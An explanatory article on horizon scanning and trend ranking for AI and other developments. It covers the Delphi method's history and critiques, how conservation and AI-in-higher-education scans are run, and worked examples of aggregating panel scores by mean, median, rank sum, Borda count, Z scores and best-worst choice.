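# Horizon scanning and trend ranking for AI developments

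## What is horizon scanning, and how does it differ from forecasting?

Horizon scanning is the organised search for early signs of change, especially developments that few people in a field have noticed yet. Government units, research institutes and groups of scientists run scans, some of them every year, and usually produce a shortlist. Forecasting means estimating how likely an event is or when it will happen. The two are easy to confuse because they share people, methods and much of their vocabulary. But they serve different purposes, so a reader who judges a scan as if it were a forecast will usually judge it wrongly.

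### One example, from signal to question

In 2025 two teams of engineers published papers on chips that work with light instead of electricity. One team's chip moves data about ten times faster than earlier designs without using more energy. The other team built an optical neural network that processes wireless signals in less than a microsecond, roughly a hundred times faster than the best digital alternatives. Each paper is a "signal", a single piece of evidence (such as a paper, a product or an incident) that something may be changing, though many signals lead nowhere.

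An issue is a possible development that someone has described in a few sentences, with one or more signals behind it, so that other people can score it. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues (2025) turned the two papers into an issue in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*. Their scan belongs to an annual series in which conservationists look for things that could affect wildlife and habitats over the next five to ten years, and it included AI chips because AI uses so much power and water. Sutherland and colleagues explain in one paragraph that if companies commercialise optical chips, data centres may need less energy, and sensors in remote places could track animals in real time. They add that cheaper computing may increase its use so much that the total environmental damage rises anyway.

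A trend is a change that already has a direction and can be followed over time. The optical chips may become part of one, the growth of AI's energy use and hardware makers' efforts to limit it, but two papers are not enough to show a direction. If optical chips went on sale and shipments rose for several years, the issue would have become a trend. The shipment figures would then serve as an indicator, a measurable quantity that shows whether an issue is growing.

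Trend ranking is the step in which people order trends by stated criteria, such as novelty, likelihood, impact or urgency. The term also covers ranking issues that may never become trends. In the conservation scan, 26 people scored 88 issues for novelty and potential impact, and optical chips ranked among the top 15.

A forecasting question on the same subject is more specific. A typical one, invented here, would be "Will any of the three largest cloud companies rent out optical AI processors to the public before 1 January 2029?" It needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide how the question is answered. These would specify which companies count, whether a chip with some electronic parts qualifies, and whose announcement settles the matter. The question leaves out most of what interested the conservationists, including the remote sensors and the worry about total energy use,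 but it allows a forecast to be proved wrong.

Questions of this kind are already common for AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, traders bet on whether METR will report, during 2026, a model with a horizon of at least three hours at 80% reliability. The market resolves according to the decision of Metaculus, another forecasting site. At one point the traders put the chance at 86%. Even a question worded this precisely could still be hard to resolve. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and one commenter on Manifold was ready to bet on "n/a",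 doubting that METR would bother to continue.

The time horizon is also a good example of a trend that can be found without a scan. METR measures it repeatedly, and its direction is clear. The open question is its speed, which people misjudge. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher revisited forecasts from 14 January of that year and found that, after only a month, those for software engineering looked much too conservative. When the forecasts were made, the best measured model succeeded half the time on tasks of about five hours.

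### Who does the judging

A panel is a group the organisers choose to judge the issues. Most panels in this field use some form of the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous judgements over repeated rounds, see the group's judgements and may revise their own. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists three features of the method: opinions are anonymous, the organisers control the feedback between rounds, and a statistic such as the median represents the group's answer.

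Delphi panels are anonymous because people in a meeting defer to famous colleagues, move towards the majority view and dislike abandoning a position they have taken in public. An anonymous panel member can change a score from 200 to 700 without being questioned. But anonymous experts cannot easily argue with one another, so most versions of Delphi let them attach reasons to their scores. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge also uses a newer variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Its participants argue openly in a workshop and then give their final estimates in private, and the organisers do not press them to agree.

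A stakeholder workshop involves a wider group of people. Those who build, use, regulate or are affected by a technology meet with a facilitator to discuss and rank issues. A nurse who works with a diagnostic system every day may know of a problem that no machine-learning professor has heard of. Workshops are often combined with Delphi rounds. The conservation panel, for example, scored its issues privately, met to discuss the best of them and then scored again.

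In a forecasting tournament, people compete by giving probabilities for precisely worded questions, and the organisers score them once the answers are known. This scoring sets a tournament apart from a panel, which normally disbands after ranking its issues. Without scores, readers can assess the panel members' judgement only by reputation.

### Looking for new issues and following old ones

CSER separates two kinds of scanning. Exploratory scanning is the search for new issues through the first signals of change. The conservationists found the optical chips this way. Each participant brought in two to five candidates from reading, colleagues and social media, without searching for a fixed subject. In issue-centred scanning, the scanner starts with a known issue and looks for further signals that confirm it is emerging, add detail or count against it. Someone assigned to optical chips would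 watch for a working product, a large order from a data-centre company, or a failed attempt to manufacture the chips at scale.

The difference affects how people search and how often. Software can collect every article that mentions "photonic processor", but only after somebody has decided that photonic processors are worth watching. An exploratory scanner often has no keyword to search for, because the field has not yet settled on a name. *Models of Horizon Scanning* (2015), from the German innovation research institute Fraunhofer ISI, covers continuous scanning with regular newsletters, scans repeated at intervals of, say, five years, and single scans on demand. Following a known issue takes nearly continuous work, whereas an exploratory scan can be annual.

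Issues also move from one kind of scanning to the other. *A Horizon Scan of Global Conservation Issues for 2016* (2015) included artificial superintelligence among its fifteen topics, when few conservationists gave AI much thought. Ten years later, Sutherland and colleagues revisited that entry and reported rapid development. AI in general would hardly be new to such a panel today, and the three AI entries in the newer scan are much narrower: optical chips, "digital twins" (detailed computer simulations of real systems) and machine learning on tiny, low-power devices.

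### What deserves attention, and how likely is it?

People use horizon scanning to find developments that deserve attention, and forecasting to estimate how likely a stated event is. Someone has to state the event before anyone can forecast it, so even an excellent forecaster may be no help with a development that nobody has thought to ask about.

This is also why scans judge novelty as well as likelihood. Suppose a panel thinks it 97% likely that data centres will use more electricity in 2030 than they do now, and 10% likely that optical processors will do a noticeable share of the world's AI computing by 2035. (Both figures are made up.) A forecaster's job would end with those two probabilities, but a scanning panel also has to rank the statements. Ranking by likelihood alone would put the electricity statement first, even though energy planners already know it. The optical statement is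 probably false, but it is more worth reporting because few readers have considered it and the consequences would be large.

Experts on horizon-scanning panels tend to drift back towards problems that are important but already well known, and organisers have to push against this. Sutherland and colleagues left recent cuts to science and conservation funding off their list, though the cuts plainly worried them, because they were already happening and widely discussed. Besides being new, an issue has to be plausible and to matter if it comes about, or the list fills up with items that are merely curious.

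The same aim leads scans to rely on thin evidence. By the time a development has ten years of data and several review articles behind it, specialists already know about it, and a scan that reports it is too late. An issue may therefore rest on two papers, as the optical chips did, or on a single product launch. This is in tension with the usual demand that policy should follow the evidence. The sensible response is to match the action to the strength of the evidence. Two papers may justify a phone call to an engineer or a small study, but they don't justify a new law.

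Horizon scanning and forecasting also differ in what counts as success. According to Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025), an article on the conservation scan, the exercise is meant to improve preparedness, not accuracy. The 2016 scan, for example, included the risk that fishing fleets would move into the central Arctic Ocean as the ice melted. In 2021 an agreement between the Arctic states, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union took effect, banning unregulated fishing there for at least 16 years. A forecaster who had given unregulated fishing a 90% chance would have scored badly, but this outcome doesn't count against the scan, because one purpose of a warning is to help prevent what it describes.

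That defence is fair, but it makes a scan hard to prove wrong. If the danger arrives, the scan was right, and if it does not, perhaps people were prepared. Sutherland and colleagues concede that they cannot tell whether naming an issue affected what happened to it. The modest ambition may be a strength, as Mongabay suggests, but it gives readers little basis for trusting one panel's shortlist over another's, a problem that forecasters do not have, whatever their other limits.

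### From RAND to the technology scans

The Delphi method was developed at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that did much of its early work for the US military. One of RAND's early projects combined the published picks of horse-racing tipsters, whose forecasts anyone could check within a day. In the first Delphi study, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Only a nuclear war could have tested their answers. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the group consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, later gave the aim as "the most reliable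 opinion consensus of a group of experts".

Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, then applied the method to the next fifty years. They approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, about half of them RAND staff or consultants. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel went through four rounds, about two months apart. In the first round, the science panel listed inventions that the world needed and could plausibly get, ranging from reliable weather forecasts to the use of telepathy. This round was a small exploratory scan in modern terms, while the later rounds, in which the experts estimated dates, were forecasting.

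An early question about AI, put to the automation panel, shows why resolution criteria matter. After the organisers had replaced a vaguer wording, the panel estimated when there would be a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150". The median date for an even chance was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. For the last round, the organisers defined "comprehends" as the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed to 1984–2000. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that rewording worked this well in general. The closer agreement also did not make the estimates accurate, because no machine could do this by 2000.

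They also acknowledged the larger limit that a study like theirs could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs and had to concentrate on what experts could extrapolate from the present. They used "forecasting" to mean mapping out possible futures and "predicting" to mean choosing a single one. CSER now uses "foresight" for the exploration of possible futures and "forecasting" for predictions from past and present data.

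RAND also published the harshest critique of Delphi, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that better questionnaire techniques should replace it. Later comparisons with ordinary meetings were more favorable, and the method remained in use. Meanwhile, governments set up permanent scanning offices. The OECD's *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2021) covers a scanning network that Australian and New Zealand agencies have shared since 2004. It also covers Policy Horizons Canada, the federal foresight office, which has operated since 2009.

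Conservation scientists first used a Delphi-style scan in 2008 and have run a global one every year since 2009. They score whether an issue belongs on the list, whereas RAND's experts had estimated when something would happen. Sackman's complaint is, if anything, harder to answer for these scans, because they give no dates to check. Other fields still adopted the approach. The International Science Council's *A guide to anticipation* (2024) reviewed 48 journal articles on scanning and foresight and found that Delphi and its variants were the most common scanning method.

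A government that wants a list of emerging technologies has many to choose from. The OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 exercises from 2020 to 2025, by government units, international bodies and others. Fraunhofer ISI's *Scan of scans*, a project that fed into the OECD paper, gathered 64 publicly available ones. Interpreting the results is harder, and the OECD describes the interpretation of early signals as a continuing difficulty. Cuhls (2019) complains in *Horizon Scanning in Foresight* that many scans supply information but leave out the work of making sense of it and acting on it. Scenario planning is part of that later work. Planners use a scan's shortlist to write several contrasting futures, then test their decisions against each.

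## How is a horizon scan run, from first search to final workshop?

The conservation scientists who picked out optical chips follow a procedure that groups in other fields have copied with small changes. Over several months, about 25 people search, score, investigate, meet and score again, then publish a list of 15 issues. People who judge new ideas in a group make fairly predictable mistakes, and most of the steps guard against one or two of them.

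### Deciding what to look for

Before the search begins, the organisers write a guiding question. They also decide which field and region to cover, how many years ahead to look, who should take part and who will use the result. Many use the STEEP checklist (social, technological, economic, environmental and political factors), which makes it harder for a group of engineers, for example, to look only at technology. A trial search can show that the field is too wide. One US Forest Service project began with "natural resources and the environment", but its organisers soon narrowed this to forests.

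The intended reader limits the length of the list. A busy official may get through 15 or 20 half-page summaries, but hardly 80.

Organisers also have to specify how broad an issue should be. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues drew lessons from eight such exercises in *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (2011). They found that broad topics attract support from more participants, and that groups tend to merge narrow topics into broad ones. The merged topics can be too broad to help the people who asked for the scan. An official can do little with "the growth of hydropower", for example, but would at least know where to look if the topic were "dams breaking up rivers in the Andean Amazon".

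### Gathering and sorting

Each participant sends the organisers short summaries of two to five issues, often after asking colleagues for ideas. Consulting them fills some of the gaps in the panel's own reading. In the global conservation scan of 2010, the panel was the usual size, but 158 people helped produce the 71 candidate issues. Searching by hand also turns up unpublished work, but it is slower than using software and the results depend on the searchers' habits.

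Sorting 71 candidates is easy. *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation* (Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues, 2016) describes a programme in which sorting was harder. The team scanned the web continuously for a group of UK government bodies led by Defra, the environment department. They logged each item's source, date and type of evidence so that others could trace it. One entry, on the discovery of the H1N1 flu virus in marine mammals, listed both an online news item and a peer-reviewed article. The team grouped the items under themes from an early workshop with policy staff. The food production theme, for instance, included a chip that texts people when their food is rotting and a farm in a wartime air-raid shelter in London.

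Then they asked whether each change was plausible, how much it would matter and what it would mean for policy. They could not judge plausibility by the prestige of the source, because early reports often come from blogs or trade associations. Where data were missing, they relied on the judgement of a range of experts. They kept the implausible items in a database so that later scans could reconsider them. This takes little effort and helps avoid losing the odd items that a scan exists to find.

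### From long list to shortlist

The conservation organisers remove the proposers' names, so that a famous professor's suggestion gets no advantage, and send all the summaries to the whole panel. Each member privately scores how well each issue suits the scan, considering novelty, plausibility and potential impact together. Members also record, in one extra spreadsheet column, whether they had already heard of the issue. This is the most direct check on the tendency to favour famous topics, because an issue most members had heard of probably isn't new, however important it may be.

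The highest-scoring issues form a shortlist about twice as long as the final list. In 2010 the organisers kept 35 issues for 15 places. They then circulated the rejected issues, and any participant could return one to the shortlist. An average score favours issues that many people find fairly good, so a danger that only one specialist understands can easily miss the shortlist.

Private scoring corrected an earlier practice of open voting. In a 2006 exercise on ecological questions for UK policy, policy makers voted by sticking gold and silver stars on posters in full view of one another. Sutherland and colleagues later moved the first vote to the weeks before the meeting, and they describe more rigorous voting as the main change they made over the years.

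Participants then cross-examine the shortlisted issues. Each person investigates about five that they did not propose, looking for evidence on both sides, so at least two or three people check every issue. The organisers assign most issues to people from outside the subject, because they should have fewer preconceptions and the specialists will speak up at the workshop anyway. This step guards against the enthusiasm of proposers, who have usually read the evidence for their issue but may not have read the evidence against it. It also exposes issues that are old ideas under new names.

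### The workshop and the second vote

At the workshop, the panel discusses the shortlisted issues one at a time. In 2010, participants could see each issue's average score, the share of the group who had heard of it, and any written comments. Only the organiser knew who had proposed or investigated each issue. Proposers had to stay silent until two other people had spoken, so the discussion could not begin with them promoting their own issue.

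Larger meetings need more structure. Sutherland and colleagues say that about 40 people can comfortably hold a discussion in one room, and that in larger groups many become frustrated because they never get to speak. For detailed work they use groups of eight to twelve, each with a facilitator and someone who types up decisions as the group makes them. They have never used professional facilitators without knowledge of the subject. The drawback is that facilitators who know the subject also have opinions about it, so in the American and Canadian exercises the organizers asked them to make clear when they were speaking for themselves.

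After the discussion, everyone scores the issues again in private. Collecting and adding up the scores takes tens of minutes, while a show of hands would take about thirty seconds, but people voting openly would again feel pressure to agree with the group. Organisers can combine the scores in several ways, and the choice of method can change the ranking. The 2010 panel also settled its final list by consensus in a closing session, which reintroduced some group pressure.

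A group member other than the proposer then rewrites each of the 15 issues, and the full panel edits the draft. All panel members become co-authors, which Sutherland and colleagues say gives them a stake in the quality of the paper and in what happens to it afterwards. It probably also gives them a reason to defend the list.

### A thousand questions about Antarctica

The Antarctic research community wanted a list of questions that the whole field would support, so it opened the search to everyone. Scientists submitted about 1,000 questions online for researchers to answer over the next two decades. The community chose 75 representatives by nomination and voting, who met at a workshop to debate, rewrite and vote out questions until 80 were left. The organisers published all the submissions in a database. In a follow-up project, 60 experts worked out what technology, access and logistics the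 research would need, and what these would cost.

An open call makes it less likely that the organisers' own circle sets the agenda. Representatives chosen by a community can also speak to funders with an authority that 25 invited people lack. But 75 people is nearly twice the number that Sutherland and colleagues find comfortable, and open debate on that scale favours confident speakers. The Antarctic group also had a different aim. It wanted the most important questions, which may be very familiar, whereas the conservation scan looks only for issues that few people are discussing.

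### The same method applied to AI in universities

*A Horizon Scan of AI and Higher Education* (Beard, Roehrick and colleagues, 2026) used the IDEA protocol, the variant in which participants argue openly but score in private. Its 27 participants, from Britain and the United States, were university leaders, education researchers, AI researchers and people from companies such as Pearson and Amazon. Twenty-one of them proposed a total of 72 issues.

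To keep the issues comparable, the organisers sent out one topic written at five levels of breadth, from the regulation of generative AI to a single module in Columbia University's writing course, and asked for issues at the middle three levels. They also circulated a briefing and five scenarios of the future, which may have stretched people's imagination but also gave everyone the same starting point.

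Each participant then judged ten issues for likelihood, timescale and novelty. Two or three people other than the proposer examined each issue. The organisers used principal components analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in how scores vary together, to separate issues still on the horizon from those already well known.

They held two workshops on Zoom in September 2025. At one, ten people discussed the issues under eleven themes and looked for connections. At the other, sixteen people discussed the issues that were most speculative, had divided the scorers most, or might need merging, rewriting or removal. Concentrating on disagreement made sense in a short meeting, since people who already agree about an issue have less to learn from discussing it.

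The organisers then cut the list to 40, aiming to remove close duplicates, badly framed issues and immediate concerns that already had broad agreement and high-level attention. Participants privately scored the remaining issues for importance and timescale. To reduce the work for slower respondents, the organisers used the first eleven replies to cut the list again, to 31. The paper lists 17 people as having completed this last survey, so six had no say on the nine issues cut at that point. This probably did little harm, because an issue outside the first eleven scorers' top 31 was unlikely to reach the final 14.

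Participants expected seven of those 14 issues to emerge within five years:

- risks to students' privacy and reputation if universities give them no protected "sandbox" for trying out AI
- failure to acquire basic skills when students hand thinking tasks to AI
- staff with too little time and money to use AI well, which could feed a university's decline
- "shadow curricula", meaning what students learn from AI without their teachers' knowledge
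- unequal access to AI skills and customised tools
- personal AI tutoring
- declining human mastery of core academic practices

They expected the other seven to take longer:

- AI companions as students' main educational relationship
- courses designed and assessed as a whole, instead of module by module
- persuasive AI tools that influence vulnerable learners
- the transfer of teachers' influence to AI systems
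- competition from new providers built around AI
- the end of the physical campus
- the need to teach students how to help reduce existential risks, such as those from AI and nuclear war

Beard and colleagues list the issues by timescale and not by score, because a strict ranking would suggest more precision than the scores had.

Some of these topics were already familiar in 2025. Teachers were arguing about students who let AI do their thinking, and about who could afford the better tools. Such topics may have survived because participants judged novelty in the earlier survey but importance in the final one, and familiar problems tend to score well on importance. Asking about novelty again at the end might have produced a list of less familiar topics.

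Beard and colleagues also report that every participant thought AI was already transforming higher education. They attribute this partly to selection, since people who doubt that AI matters will not give up days to discuss it, but they had still expected someone to argue the other side, if only as a devil's advocate. To make sure someone does, CSER recommends secretly asking some participants to criticise any emerging consensus or to propose things that run against the expected trends.

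### Who should take part

A panel can find only what its members, or the people they ask, have come across, so organisers look for people who think differently from one another (cognitive diversity). Because this is hard to measure, they usually use demographic diversity as a rough substitute. CSER's list of useful differences includes geography, profession, prior beliefs and lived experience. Language barriers make a diverse panel harder to assemble, and scans run by researchers tend to recruit mostly researchers.

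The AI and higher education scan might have benefited from including more of the people the technology affects. Most of its issues concern what will happen to students, but the organisers recruited from university leadership, research and business. They describe how students from marginalised groups are accused of cheating more often, even though they are no more likely to cheat. Those students could probably have told the panel a lot about how this changes their use of AI.

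Some old experiments support inviting non-experts. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) collects studies that compared experts with other people. In one, panels of 26 experts and 25 housewives gave remarkably similar views on the future of communications in the home. Another researcher repeated a Delphi study of 58 senior scientists and science administrators, first with 192 engineering students and then with 43 sociology students, and found no significant differences. The most useful study for scanning compared health-planning groups. The experts produced higher-quality plans, but the consumers produced more innovative ones, which the experts found unacceptable. A scan needs both abilities, and if specialists alone do the final scoring, they may vote out the ideas that the other participants were invited to supply.

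Expertise still has some value. In a study of computing staff and naval personnel, Delphi panels became more accurate from round to round on questions from their own field, and less accurate on questions from outside it. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, take this as slight evidence that knowledge matters, and they recommend 5 to 20 experts from different specialities. The study is also a reason for some caution about the conservation protocol, in which people score many issues they know little about. Giving them time to investigate a few issues and holding a workshop where the specialists speak should reduce this problem but not remove it.

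It is hard to recruit a wide range of participants. For *Identifying the Science and Technology Dimensions of Emerging Public Policy Issues* (2014), Parker, Acland and colleagues invited 930 policy professionals to suggest issues, and 79 replied. They then approached 352 scientists, and 25 replied. They invited 131 people to the workshop, and 55 came. Scientists made up 41% of those invited but 56% of those who came, while the share from consultancies, charities and industry fell from 23% to 11%. The stated purpose was to find issues that would need public dialogue, yet the organisers drew all their invitations from a database of people interested in science and policy. An open call on websites and social media reaches a wider group, but the people who respond are self-selected.

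Sutherland and colleagues found that policy makers are especially likely to cancel too late to be replaced, so in two exercises they involved the absentees in refining the results afterwards. For the American exercise they invited people as individuals rather than delegates, which gave participants more freedom to look beyond their employers' immediate priorities. They still warn that participants may have agendas. A fairly large and varied group, clear criteria and equal votes limit the influence of any one agenda but do little to correct an assumption that everyone shares.

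### Do structured rounds beat ordinary meetings?

Rowe and Wright counted the experiments that had compared Delphi with the alternatives. Delphi groups did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one, and tied in two. In another study, Delphi groups did better on almanac questions, which are about facts anyone could look up, but worse on forecasts.

Averaging the answers of people who never interact is a tougher alternative to beat, because it costs almost nothing. Delphi did better in twelve studies and worse in two, again with two ties. Only five of the twelve reported significant gains, and two of those five may have used the same data. In the other seven, the gains were inconsistent, statistically weak or limited to certain conditions. Rowe and Wright say the improvement is not always large and may not be worth the time and expense.

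One of their own experiments helps explain where the gains come from. Between rounds, some participants saw the other members' reasons, some saw only averages, and some saw nothing. Those who saw reasons changed their answers less readily, but when they did, they tended to move towards the truth. The other two groups made bigger changes that did not tend to bring them closer to it. There is also some evidence that the most accurate members keep their answers while the less accurate ones change theirs, which makes the average more accurate. Three rounds are generally enough, since accuracy seems to stop improving after the third or fourth and people drop out along the way.

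Most of this evidence comes from simplified laboratory versions of Delphi. The subjects were often students, the questions were often trivia such as the diameter of Jupiter, and the feedback was often a bare average. Rowe and Wright argue that such weak versions are a poor test of the technique. Better experiments might therefore show larger gains, but this can't be assumed. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique* points out that validation studies are few and often leave out the relevant conditions. It appeared in the journal that published Rowe and Wright's earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999).

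Horizon scans also differ from the method in these experiments because a conservation panel talks face to face between its two votes. That makes a scan closer to the nominal group technique, in which people estimate, talk and then estimate again. Of six studies comparing that technique with Delphi, two favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference. The 1999 review likewise found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured methods. Talking lets people explain themselves properly, but it also restores some of the influence that eloquent members lose when responses are anonymous.

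More importantly, the experiments mostly tested whether groups accurately answered questions written by someone else. They provide reasonable evidence for scoring privately and giving written reasons, but little evidence on whether a structured panel is better at finding important new issues than an ordinary committee, or than one well-read analyst with a month to spend on it.

### Sackman's objection and the replies

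In *Delphi Critique* (1975), Sackman expanded the case from his 1974 RAND report into a book. His main objection was that Delphi makes opinion look like fact. In the report, he argues that the organisers average experts' quick impressions of vaguely described events. The reader sees a median date with a neat range around it and mistakes it for a systematic prediction.

When Sackman took part in a Delphi study of home communications for Bell Canada, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. The study's director had told participants to expect about an hour. Sackman compared the results of these quick impressions to inkblot tests, in which people see their own concerns in a shapeless picture. If he is right, agreement among participants doesn't show that an answer is correct.

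Sackman also thought that the Delphi method itself partly produced the agreement between experts, and he cited an experiment from the 1930s as evidence. McGregor asked people to estimate the coming year's membership of the US Communist Party, which then had about 35,000 members. With no information, the middle half of the answers ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. When the same people later received membership figures that McGregor had multiplied by five, the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000, so they agreed closely on an answer that was badly wrong. Sackman saw a rough parallel with the second round of a Delphi study, when experts learn the group's median. Those who still disagree may also give way just to avoid filling in the form again.

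Sackman's critique of Delphi drew fierce replies, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* gave a whole issue to them. Olaf Helmer, one of Delphi's inventors, called the critique a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception, but he accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified and that the method needed more research. Another defender, Twiss, said that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but admitted that publication by RAND gave them some credence. Others blamed the careless execution of the early studies. OBrien, who recounts the dispute, concluded in 1978 that after 25 years of use the method's validity was "still unestablished". The experiments Rowe and Wright later collected are a better reply, because they show that the rounds often improve accuracy, if only modestly.

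The complaint about snap judgements applies less to horizon scans, because someone who has spent weeks looking into five issues can judge them much better than someone with 19 seconds per question. Scores on the initial long list may still be hasty. Scans that use the IDEA protocol also do not seek consensus, so participants have less reason to give way. The McGregor effect is harder to rule out, because the conservation panel saw its average scores before voting again, and the averages themselves may have caused some of the later agreement. Organisers could test this by showing half the panel only the reasons, though Rowe and Wright recommend showing both reasons and averages.

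They say the least about checking earlier results. Some Delphi researchers went back to experts years later to ask whether the forecast events had happened. Sackman called this "Delphi validating itself", because it used one opinion poll to confirm another. When the conservation scientists reviewed their first global scan, they used a Delphi-style panel to judge how the issues had developed, but they also counted mentions of each issue in journals and newspapers.

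## How do panel scores become a ranking?

After the last vote, the organisers of a scan have a spreadsheet with a row for each issue and a column for each panellist. To publish a ranking, they must decide what to rank the issues by and how to combine the scores of panellists who disagree. Either decision can change which issue comes first.

### What the scores measure

Organisers choose mainly from six criteria. Novelty is how few people in the field know about an issue. Plausibility is whether it could happen at all, and likelihood is how probable it is. Impact is how much would change if it happened. Urgency is how soon somebody has to act, so a distant danger can be urgent if preparing takes years. Tractability is how much difference a given amount of effort would make.

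Some panels score the criteria separately. In a 2008 scan of environmental issues for the UK, Sutherland and colleagues asked for four scores from 1 to 9: how likely the issue was to be imminent, how much it would affect society's goals, how new it was to the participants, and whether it belonged in the final 25. Other panels, like that of the annual conservation scan, combine the criteria in a single score. In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), 27 people gave each of 70 issues a single score from 1 to 1000. Using one score saves a lot of work but hides people's reasons. Under the rules of *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, a score of 1 could mean that an issue was already well known, or that it was obscure and unlikely to do much to the environment, so an organiser could not tell from a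 low average which reason applied.

Separate scores also show how far the possible orders diverge. Sutherland, Allison and colleagues, in *Enhancing the value of horizon scanning through collaborative review*, took 15 issues from an earlier conservation scan to representatives of 12 organisations. The representatives rated each issue's urgency for their own organisation from 1 (no plans even to track it) to 6 (committed to acting now), and its impact on their work from 1 to 3. They also said whether they had heard of it before. These are the results for four of the issues:

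| Issue | Had heard of it | Median urgency (1–6) | Median impact (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sediments that start releasing nitrogen instead of absorbing it | 15% | 2 | 2 |
| Microplastic pollution | 23% | 3 | 2 |
| Moving species to new areas as the climate changes | 92% | 5 | 3 |
| Effects of forest-protection schemes on grassland and other habitats | 85% | 6 | 3 |

The sediments rank first by novelty and last by urgency. Both rankings are correct, but a research funder looking for neglected topics would want the one by novelty, and a charity planning next year's work would want the one by urgency. Tractability can also change the order. Under the rating scheme, an organisation could commit to acting on an issue of minor impact, because some small problems are easy to deal with.

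Impact and urgency also depend on the reader. The Woodland Trust works only on British woodland and had little use for the marine issues, while most of the 15 issues mattered to some part of BirdLife International. Organisers who want one list for everybody have to decide how much weight to give each criterion and each kind of reader, because statistics can't determine those weights.

### Three panellists and three trends

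Even with a single criterion, the arithmetic matters. Suppose three panellists score three trends out of 10:

| | Trend A | Trend B | Trend C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panellist 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Panellist 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Panellist 3 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Mean | 5.0 | 5.67 | 6.67 |
| Median | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Rank sum (lower is better) | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The mean of A's scores is (7 + 7 + 1) / 3 = 5.0. The same calculation for B and C gives 5.67 and 6.67, so C comes first. The median, the middle score, puts A first and C last.

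For the rank sum, the organisers replace each panellist's scores with ranks, from 1 for the favourite to 3 for the least favourite, and add them up. Trend A gets 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, B gets 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, and C gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7. The lowest total wins, so A is first again. The Borda count, a voting method from eighteenth-century France, is the same calculation with the scale reversed, so the highest total wins. With two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, A has 4 points, B has 3 and C has 2.

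The mean gives a different ranking from the others because the panellists use the scale differently. Panellists 1 and 2 score only between 5 and 7, and each puts A two points above C. Panellist 3 uses nearly the whole scale and puts C nine points above A, which outweighs the other two panellists' combined four-point preference for A. Perhaps panellist 3 has seen something alarming about C that the others missed, or perhaps they give extreme scores to everything. The scores would look the same in both cases, so it helps to collect written reasons as well.

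Ranks give every panellist the same influence, but they treat a mild preference and a very strong one alike. Sutherland and colleagues mostly used mean scores in their early exercises. They later came to think the mean rank is probably better, because differences in how people vote affect it less.

Wintle and colleagues used a compromise, the Z score. They subtracted each person's mean from their scores, then divided by that person's standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the scores are). Someone who scores everything between 5 and 7 then counts about as much as someone who ranges from 1 to 10, but a panellist who puts one issue far above the rest can still move it up the ranking. In the example, the average Z scores are 0.35 for A, −0.02 for B and −0.32 for C, so A stays first.

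With rank sums, the order at the top of a long list can depend on which weak candidates the organisers removed beforehand. Suppose the list also contains two weaker trends, D and E. Panellists 1 and 2 put them at the bottom, while panellist 3 puts them between B and A. A's rank sum rises to 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 and B's stays at 6, so B is now first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

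### Asking for choices instead of scores

Organisers can avoid the scale by showing people two issues at a time and asking which matters more. In the example, A beats B by two votes to one and beats C by the same margin, and adding D and E doesn't change either result. But pairwise comparison can produce a cycle. If one person's order is A, B, C, another's is B, C, A and a third's is C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Comparing every pair is also slow, since 40 issues make 780 pairs.

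Best-worst choice gets most of the information that comparing every pair would, with fewer questions. Respondents see a small set of items and pick the best and the worst. In a set of four, those two picks settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving the order of the middle two unknown. Rudd and Fleishman (2014), in *Policymakers' and Scientists' Ranks of Research Priorities for Resource-Management Policy*, used this method to rank 40 research questions by how much the answers would improve US policy on natural resources. Each of their 602 respondents judged 24 random sets of four. Because respondents chose between questions instead of rating them, they could not call everything "very important" or give everything a middling score.

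A statistical model then turned the choices into scores that add up to 100. A question with a score of 4 counts as twice as important to the respondents as one with a score of 2, and random choices would have given every question 2.5. The top question, about how much water people and ecosystems will need over the next century, scored 5.3, and the bottom one scored 0.5. The scores are relative, so one question would have come first even if all 40 had been useless. Sutherland and colleagues estimate that such a survey can handle at most about 40 items.

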